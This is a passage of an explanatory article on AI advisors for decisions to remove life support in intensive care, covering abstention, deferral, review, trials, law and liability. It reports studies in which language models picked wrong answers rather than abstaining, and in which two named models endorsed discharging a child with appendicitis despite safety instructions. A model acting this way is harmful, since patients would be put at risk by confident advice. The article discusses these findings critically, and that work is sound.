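Chow's rule can be used only if someone sets the penalty for passing a case on. *Learning to defer* uses clinicians' past decisions to estimate when the clinician is likely to do better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains two components together. One predicts the outcome, and the other determines whether to give that prediction or leave the case to the expert. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead estimates the outcome and each expert's reliability separately.

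For example, a model may be right 80% of the time about both patients like A and patients like B. A's doctor would be right 70% of the time, but B's doctor has just heard him cough and would be right 95% of the time. A rule based only on the model's confidence would treat both patients the same way. With learning to defer, the model would make a recommendation for A and leave the decision about B to his doctor.

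Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to algorithms that learn when to defer. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, their system deferred on 36% of patients, while the ordinary version had to defer on 69% to reach the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

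Learning to defer is much better suited to decisions about taking patients off a ventilator to breathe on their own than to decisions about withdrawing life support, because it requires data on when clinicians were right. A hospital can get that data within about two days of an extubation. After a withdrawal, the patient's death seems to confirm the doctor's judgement, so the software would learn that doctors who withdraw support are almost never wrong. It would then defer to them most readily on the decisions that nobody can check.

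### How much do these methods withhold, and what gets through?

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system built and tested on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care and emergency departments. COMPOSER uses a form of conformal prediction to compare each new record with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the record resembles neither group, perhaps because data are missing or wrong, the system marks it "indeterminate".

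In intensive care, the sepsis-prediction model COMPOSER withheld 25 to 28% of predictions for periods without sepsis and 12 to 14% for periods with it. At a second hospital, it gave 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 from a simpler model. The two models also differed in other ways, so abstention may explain only part of the improvement. About three in four of COMPOSER's alarms were still false.

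Two emergency departments later adopted the system, and deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The result came from a quality improvement project, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the software, let alone to its abstentions.

The evidence on removing support is much more limited. Igarashi (2023), in *42nd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, describes a model that predicts extubation failure and reports its uncertainty, and that was more accurate than a version that didn't report uncertainty. At a second hospital, with 88 patients, the reported figures imply that the model flagged about 47 patients, including 8 of the 11 whose extubation failed. A doctor who followed every warning would have kept about 39 patients on the ventilator needlessly.

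Studies of medical images show that the effect of withholding predictions depends on how many are withheld. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the software withheld 1.8% of predictions, and the error rate in the rest fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but 22 of the original 34 errors remained. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, the software kept only the quarter of gut images it was most certain about, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Staff would have had to examine the other three-quarters, which contained most of the abnormalities still to be found.

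### Do language models know when to abstain?

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told five language models that they could abstain. On average, the models still chose a wrong answer about 70% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced this to about 48%.

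When open questions lacked essential facts, the same models gave advice too soon in 19% of cases that sounded urgent and 81% of those that didn't. A model may therefore show no caution when a question about stopping treatment is calmly worded. When asked to write discharge notes for a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the dangerous discharge even with the safety instructions. A model could just as easily draft a plan for withdrawing life support when a doctor asks for one.

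The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often models choose it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions with no correct answer. On difficult real cases, GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when the option read "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an option to abstain made most models less certain, but deleting key facts from the question had much less effect. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden.

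These were mostly exam questions, and some of the models have newer successors. But *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) found large differences between three more recent models. Each model saw 50 invented patients at four stages, from a quarter of the facts revealed to all of them. It could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all make the same choice.

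Giving the models the option to ask did little to improve safety. When Qwen, one of the models, could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask, it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones.

Developers should use ordinary software, rather than the language model, to decide when to give no recommendation. The software can check whether a sedative is on the drug chart or a blood test is a day old, and block the recommendation before the model writes anything.

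### Three alternatives to silence

An AI that gives no recommendation should explain why, because there can be more than one reason. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses between "adjust" and "hold" for a ventilator. It chooses "hold" when the settings are acceptable, but also when there is too little evidence to change them safely. A doctor needs to know which reason applies, because only the second calls for more tests.

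If the probability is reliable but the decision depends on the patient's values, the advisor can give a forecast without a recommendation, as the assessing physicians do in the cardiac arrest trials. If one of the blocking conditions makes the probability unreliable, the advisor should withhold the forecast too.

When a missing fact could change the advice, the advisor would do better to request a test than to make a recommendation. For the woman, that might be a repeat examination once the sedative has worn off. The advisor should say which results would lead to which advice, and request nothing if every result would lead to the same advice. Yang and Wu's experiment shows why this matters. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after facts it had asked for (68%) than after facts picked at random (57%), but its diagnoses were no more likely to be correct. It also asked for more facts in half the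 cases where it already had them all.

The third alternative is *a supervised test of removal*, such as a breathing trial, a skipped dialysis session followed by a blood test, or a lower flow on a heart-lung machine. It suits patients for whom the advisor can't yet recommend removal. At a d of 30% and an L of 9, taking out the breathing tube has an expected loss of 2.7, but a failed breathing trial usually causes a few minutes of hard breathing. No such test exists for the woman's prognosis, because stopping her ventilator might show whether she can breathe on her own but not whether she would have woken.

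### The case against abstaining

When an advisor gives no recommendation, the patient stays on the ventilator. If the advisor withholds advice on 20 patients who are ready to come off and each waits another day, together they spend 20 extra days on ventilators. A dying patient may spend that extra day on treatment she would refuse. An advisor that often abstains when the question is whether to remove support, but freely recommends adding it, would also push a unit towards more treatment, even though nobody chose that policy.

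Missing measurements can reflect unequal access to testing (You et al.). If the AI gives no recommendation when data are missing, patients at hospitals that do fewer tests could stay on life support longest. Every abstention should therefore come with a next step and a time by which someone will take it.

Abstention also leaves doctors with a run of difficult patients, perhaps at the end of a night shift, because the software handles the easy ones. An estimate of their performance based on their ordinary mix of cases may then be too high.

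Clinicians may also infer something from the lack of a recommendation. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and chose treatments. They saw three cases without AI and then six with it. For about half of the clinicians, the software withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions with withheld or wrong predictions.

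| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. After the three cases without AI, the clinicians whose software would withhold predictions had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it to mean that the patient didn't, or the predictions they could see may have distracted them from the missing one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to such software and by 2 among those who had used it, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

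None of these decisions involved removing life support. But an advisor could cause a similar problem if it showed poor forecasts for a patient's heart and kidneys but withheld the forecast for her brain. Her doctors might then give too little weight to the chance that she would wake. So abstention could prolong one patient's treatment and contribute to ending another's too early.

### Measuring the harm of abstaining

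Developers often report how many cases their software withholds and how accurate it is on the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on business software, argues that these figures don't show what happens to the withheld cases. A hospital should also follow the patients for whom the AI gives no recommendation, and record how long each waited for a decision, what the clinician decided and the outcome.

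It also needs a comparison. In liberation, the advisor could generate a recommendation for every patient, including those on whom it would abstain. For those patients, the hospital would choose at random whether the doctor sees the recommendation or only the abstention and its reason. The comparison should exclude patients with a blocking condition, because the recommendations for them could be badly wrong.

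Suppose each group has 100 patients, and taking a patient off life support too early counts as 9 times as harmful as keeping one on needlessly. With the recommendations shown, 8 patients come off too early and 10 stay on needlessly, for a total harm of 8 × 9 + 10 = 82. With abstention, 5 come off too early and 30 stay on needlessly, for a total of 5 × 9 + 30 = 75. Abstaining looks slightly better, but if each abstention takes staff time equivalent to 0.1 units of harm, its total rises to 85, which is slightly worse than showing the recommendations. The hospital would have to estimate some of the needless days, for example from how soon patients passed a breathing trial and did well afterwards.

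This design won't work for withdrawal, because the hospital can't count premature removals. The hospital could instead adapt the earlier test on past cases with known outcomes, showing some doctors a forecast and others an abstention. On the unit, it can measure how often staff did the test the advisor recommended, how long families waited for a meeting, and how many days patients spent on treatment they turned out to have refused in writing.

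## Who should review the advice before anyone acts on it?

Somebody has to decide what happens to the patient, whether an AI advisor makes a recommendation or abstains. The more harm a mistake would do, and the harder it would be to undo, the more independent the review should be. A nurse and a doctor following a protocol can start a breathing trial. Before life support is withdrawn because recovery looks unlikely, a doctor who hasn't seen the AI's prognosis should make one, and there should be a conversation with the patient or surrogate.

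### Matching the reviewer to the act

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes through delay and staff time. Suppose 2 in 100 recommendations to withdraw support are wrong, a reviewer catches half the errors, and L (the loss from premature removal) is 49. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 49 = 0.49. Three days of waiting in a deep coma had a burden of 0.1 in the earlier example, so a one-day review is easily worth it.

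A wrong recommendation to start a breathing trial puts the patient through a few minutes of hard breathing. If that harm is scored as 0.05 and 20% of trials fail, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 0.01 of harm per patient on average. Waiting for a consultant could do more harm than that.

| Act | Who reviews it | What the AI hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised test, such as a breathing trial or a small cut in norepinephrine | The bedside team, following a protocol | The chance of success, any missing check, and the readings at which staff should end the test |
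| Extubation of a high-risk patient, or removal of ECMO tubes | A senior doctor | The risk of failure with its range, the signs against removal, what might lower the risk, and a plan for restarting support |
| Withdrawal because recovery looks unlikely | A doctor who makes an independent prognosis, with the patient or surrogate | A forecast without a recommendation, the signs that point to recovery, the tests still to come, and what staff could restart |
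| Withdrawal that somebody disputes | An ethics committee, board or court | The same information, with every earlier forecast and its date |

The man with pneumonia has a 9% risk of failure, no worse than average, so his own doctor can decide. Another patient might have a 35% risk because his cough has weakened since the morning. The advisor should point out the weak cough to the senior doctor, even if it recommends extubation, and say whether clearing phlegm would change the advice. The plan should name the person who will put the tube back if the patient tires, and that person should stay within reach for at least a day, because most failures occur in that time.

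A few patients survive after their life support stops, so the woman's doctors should agree with her sons beforehand on what to do if she breathes well on her own or begins to wake.

### A second opinion that is independent

A second doctor should examine the patient and write down a prognosis before seeing anyone else's, including the AI's. Just reading the first doctor's notes and the AI's score adds little. If each doctor misses half of all wrong prognoses and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss a quarter, compared with half if the second doctor simply follows the first.

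It is less clear how much writing down a judgement first protects doctors from bad advice. Clinicians made their own judgement first in both experiments. In the simulated unit they stopped most of the dangerous doses, but in Bruun and colleagues' trial the second estimate still swayed them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show whether the order matters. Writing down a judgement first still seems worthwhile, because it takes a minute or two and lets the hospital see later how much the AI changed its doctors' judgements.

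A recent English case shows how second opinions can fall short. *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier NHS Trust* (2026), a Court of Appeal case, concerned Robert Barnor, 68, who had extensive brain damage from strokes and needed dialysis twice a week. His doctors considered further treatment futile. His family said he squeezed their hands and blinked when they asked him to.

The hospital consulted three outside specialists, and all three agreed with its doctors. But only two examined Barnor, and only one met the family. The specialist who never examined him mostly advised the hospital on procedure, and Lord Justice Baker wrote that this was plainly not a conventional second opinion.

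That specialist's report did contain a useful rule. The hospital should ask an outside doctor whether they would take a different view, take over the patient's care and offer the treatment, not whether they support the team's approach. A doctor could much more easily say yes to the second question just to be polite.

The AI should not count as the second opinion. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes an invented case by Collins and colleagues in which two doctors disagree and the AI agrees with one of them. This should not be treated as a two-to-one majority, because the AI may have learned from patients whose doctors withdrew support for the same reasons, in which case its recommendation partly repeats their judgment.

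### Time-limited trials

If the prognosis is still uncertain, the doctors and the patient or surrogate can agree on a *time-limited trial*. They continue treatment for a set period and decide in advance which signs will determine what happens next. *Admission to intensive care*, a review about very old patients, supports such trials because predictions become more stable as doctors see how the patient responds, and because families who were overwhelmed on the first day have time to understand the illness and explain what the patient would want.

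Some of the evidence that waiting adds information comes from cancer patients. *Intensive care of the cancer patient* describes a study in Paris that offered patients full treatment for a limited time instead of refusing them intensive care. Measurements at admission did not clearly distinguish the patients who would survive intensive care from those who would not. The non-survivors had significantly more organ failure only after the third day.

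The self-fulfilling prophecy can affect such studies too. The *Consensus statement for cancer patients requiring intensive care support* discusses a study in which patients whose organ failure was getting worse after day five had a high risk of dying. But doctors had already limited treatment for almost all the patients who died after that day, so nobody knows how they would have done with full support. The statement also warns against using the same length for every treatment trial, because the best length seems to differ between solid tumours and blood cancers.

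An advisor could propose how long to wait based on when useful results will arrive. If the woman in the coma has only one bad sign, her doctors and sons might agree on four more days, with another examination and a repeat brainwave test once any sedative has cleared. They should agree beforehand on what each result would mean. The advisor should use the same model and the same definition of recovery for both estimates, so that any difference reflects a change in her condition and not in the software.

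A trial can also harm the patient. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* questions whether doctors should offer a trial to people with a low chance of survival. It cites a finding that only 26% of intensive care patients aged 80 or over had regained their earlier level of function after a year. Like other objections to waiting, this one is strongest when the patient would be in distress during the trial.

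Better care and better forecasts are separate possible benefits of time-limited trials. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in several hospitals of whether these trials improve care. The study was designed as a quality improvement project, so other changes in the hospitals could account for part of any benefit.

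### Ethics consultation

Researchers have tested ethics consultation in randomised trials. *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit* describes one with 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care. For 174 of them, an ethicist got involved without waiting for a dispute. The ethicist assessed each patient's capacity and preferences, helped the surrogate with decisions and followed the patient until discharge.

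Studies usually find that, among patients who died, those who had an ethics consultation spent less time in treatment. *Clinical ethics consultations* reports one study in which 173 such patients spent fewer days in hospital, in intensive care and on a ventilator than 156 who died without a consultation. The consultations may have spared patients unwanted treatment, or some patients may have died who would have survived with longer treatment.

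Death rates help to separate these explanations. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* pooled ten randomised trials of various kinds of help for surrogates. With help, the risk of death was 3% higher (plausible range 2% lower to 8% higher), and patients who died spent about two fewer days in intensive care. This is fairly reassuring, but the trials can't rule out some premature removals. If half the patients would have died anyway, an 8% increase in risk would mean four extra deaths per 100. The shorter stays are also in doubt, since a newer analysis, *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, found no significant difference in length of stay for any type of help it examined.

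None of this evidence concerns AI advice. Collins and colleagues looked for ethics consultations about AI and found no documented cases, according to Kusterbeck.

An ethics committee can check whether the sons have been properly heard and whether the doctors have confused a prognosis with a value judgement. It also needs the independent prognosis, because it can't tell whether the woman's chance is 4% or 20%.

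### When nobody answers

Staff who get too many alerts start to ignore them (alert fatigue). Suppose software reassesses patients every hour, and three of them become ready for a breathing trial and stay ready for eight hours. If it sends an alert for each of them every hour, staff get 24 alerts about three decisions. It should send one alert per patient and repeat it only if the patient's condition changes or a deadline passes. Suggestions for breathing trials can wait for the morning round, but staff need to know right away if a patient's blood pressure falls after a dose reduction.

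At night, one doctor may be covering the whole unit, so when to remove support should depend on who is there to restore it. A nurse who is watching the monitor can lower norepinephrine slightly at three in the morning. A high-risk extubation should wait until somebody who can put the tube back is in the unit. A withdrawal based on prognosis rarely needs to happen overnight, but a patient who has refused further treatment shouldn't have to endure it until the day shift.

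If nobody answers, life support continues. Silence should never count as consent to removal, whether from a doctor who hasn't opened an alert or a son who hasn't returned a call. Even at the end of a time-limited trial, somebody must confirm that the agreed signs are present and that no one has changed their mind.

A reviewer's silence isn't a decision to withdraw or continue life support. An unanswered request should pass to the next named person after a set time, such as a few minutes for a patient who may need support restarted, a few hours for a breathing trial, and a day for a family meeting. Otherwise a patient could stay on a ventilator all weekend because one doctor was busy on Friday.

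Equipment failure can also determine the outcome before anyone has reviewed the decision. Barnor's long-term dialysis line blocked on 30 January 2026. His doctors fitted a temporary one, decided not to replace the permanent line, and told the family on 6 February. His last session was on 11 February. He died on 27 February, the day a court was due to consider his best interests.

The outside specialists had written their reports the previous October and November. The family say they didn't get them until 11 February, although the hospital's records suggest it shared one earlier. According to the hospital's own evidence, such dialysis lines last about six months, so the hospital could have foreseen the problem. An advisor could compare the expected life of a line or a heart-lung circuit with the time a review would take, and prompt the team to start it early.

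### Who has the last word?

The law determines how far a dispute can go. The table shows what happens in four places if doctors want to withdraw life support from a patient who can't make their own medical decisions and the family objects.

| Place | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | In principle, the treating doctor decides after consulting colleagues and the patient's representative |
| Texas | A hospital committee reviews the case, and support may stop 25 days after formal notice if the committee agrees with the doctor |
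| Ontario | The doctor needs the surrogate's consent or a ruling from a specialist board |
| England | The responsible health service body must apply to a court, although this rule is under appeal |

Dutch doctors formally have the most authority. *Varying (preferred) levels of involvement in treatment decision-making* describes the national guideline and a law that has explicitly required shared decision-making since 2020. A representative's decision to stop treatment doesn't automatically carry the same weight as the patient's own, and doctors must check whether it serves the patient's best interests.

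Doctors don't always use this authority. For *Putting family before patient*, van Erp, Span and colleagues interviewed ten Dutch nursing home doctors about nine unresponsive patients, who had been injured an average of 14 years earlier. In every case, the family's request to continue treatment had outweighed the diagnosis and prognosis. The researchers chose patients whose treatment had continued, so the study can't show how often families prevail.

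Under the Texas *Health and Safety Code*, the treating doctor can't sit on the review committee, and life support continues during the review. The surrogate must get at least seven days' written notice of the meeting, and can attend it and get the patient's records. If the committee finds the treatment inappropriate, the doctor must try to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide it. A court can extend the 25-day transfer period only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding such a provider, so the extension doesn't depend on whether the committee was right.

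Texas also forbids the committee to judge the patient's quality of life. If an AI forecast counted survival with a disability as a poor outcome, the number given to the committee would already include such a judgement, so a hospital there would need a forecast of survival alone.

Ontario's rule comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013). Hassan Rasouli had been unconscious on life support since 2010. His doctors saw no realistic hope of recovery and wanted to withdraw it, but his wife refused. Five of the seven judges held that withdrawing life support counts as treatment under Ontario's consent law, so the doctors needed her agreement. If they thought her refusal was against his best interests, they could apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, which can overrule a surrogate. The other two judges held that the law didn't cover withdrawal and that the courts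 should decide.

In England, the Court of Appeal rejected an argument by Barnor's hospital that stopping dialysis was a "clinical decision" and so left a court nothing to consider. When a patient lacks capacity, doctors must make every decision in the patient's best interests. If discussion and mediation don't resolve a dispute, the health service must take it to the Court of Protection, although that court can't force a doctor to give treatment the doctor considers inappropriate.

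The ruling may not last. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* describes the ruling as hard to reconcile with an earlier Supreme Court decision, under which patients without capacity can't demand more than patients who have it. The UK Supreme Court's case page for *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* (2026) lists a hearing for 12 and 13 January 2027.

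If hospitals are allowed to treat withdrawing life support as a purely clinical decision, a low score from an AI could become the clinical reason for not offering treatment, and the family's disagreement would count for less.

### Rules for the software

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the American exemption for decision-support software doesn't cover software that processes medical images or signals from monitoring equipment. This condition affects many tools in intensive care. An advisor that analyses brainwaves or the timing of breaths would therefore count as a medical device, while one that uses only blood results and written notes might not, even though its advice could be equally dangerous.

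FDA's January 2026 guidance also makes some allowance for software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will decide when that is the case. A developer could hardly claim this allowance for software that recommends withdrawing life support, because continuing is nearly always an option that some patients would choose.

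Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for advice to withdraw life support.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit checks, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Most advisors on life support would fall under the later date. The rules could change again before then, because the European Commission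 has proposed making medical device law the main framework for AI-enabled medical devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

### Who is liable?

The doctor who acts usually remains responsible, whether they follow or override the advice. According to University Hospital Southampton's *The Mental Capacity Act and clinical decisions*, English law protects a doctor who reasonably believed that they were acting in the patient's best interests. An AI's forecast could help show that the belief was reasonable, but not if the patient was still sedated and the doctor never checked the drug chart.

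Texas law protects doctors who withdraw support under a patient's directive, unless they fail to use the care that a doctor of ordinary prudence and skill would use in similar circumstances. It separately protects doctors who complied with the committee procedure. If most careful doctors came to use an AI advisor, ignoring its advice might look imprudent, even when the advice was poor.

Fear of liability could already influence doctors. In another of Collins and colleagues' invented cases, an AI rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends holding him in hospital. The doctor disagrees but worries about the consequences of ignoring the software. Hospital policy makes the doctor responsible for the decision.

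Hospitals can accidentally make doctors more likely to defer to the software if it requires a written reason only when they override it, because agreeing becomes quicker and looks safer. The software should require a reason either way, and store it with the advice, the doctor's earlier judgement and the reviewers' names. Those records would also help a court decide whether the hospital used the tool on the wrong kind of patient, or whether the developer overstated its accuracy. In either case, the doctor may not be the only one at fault.
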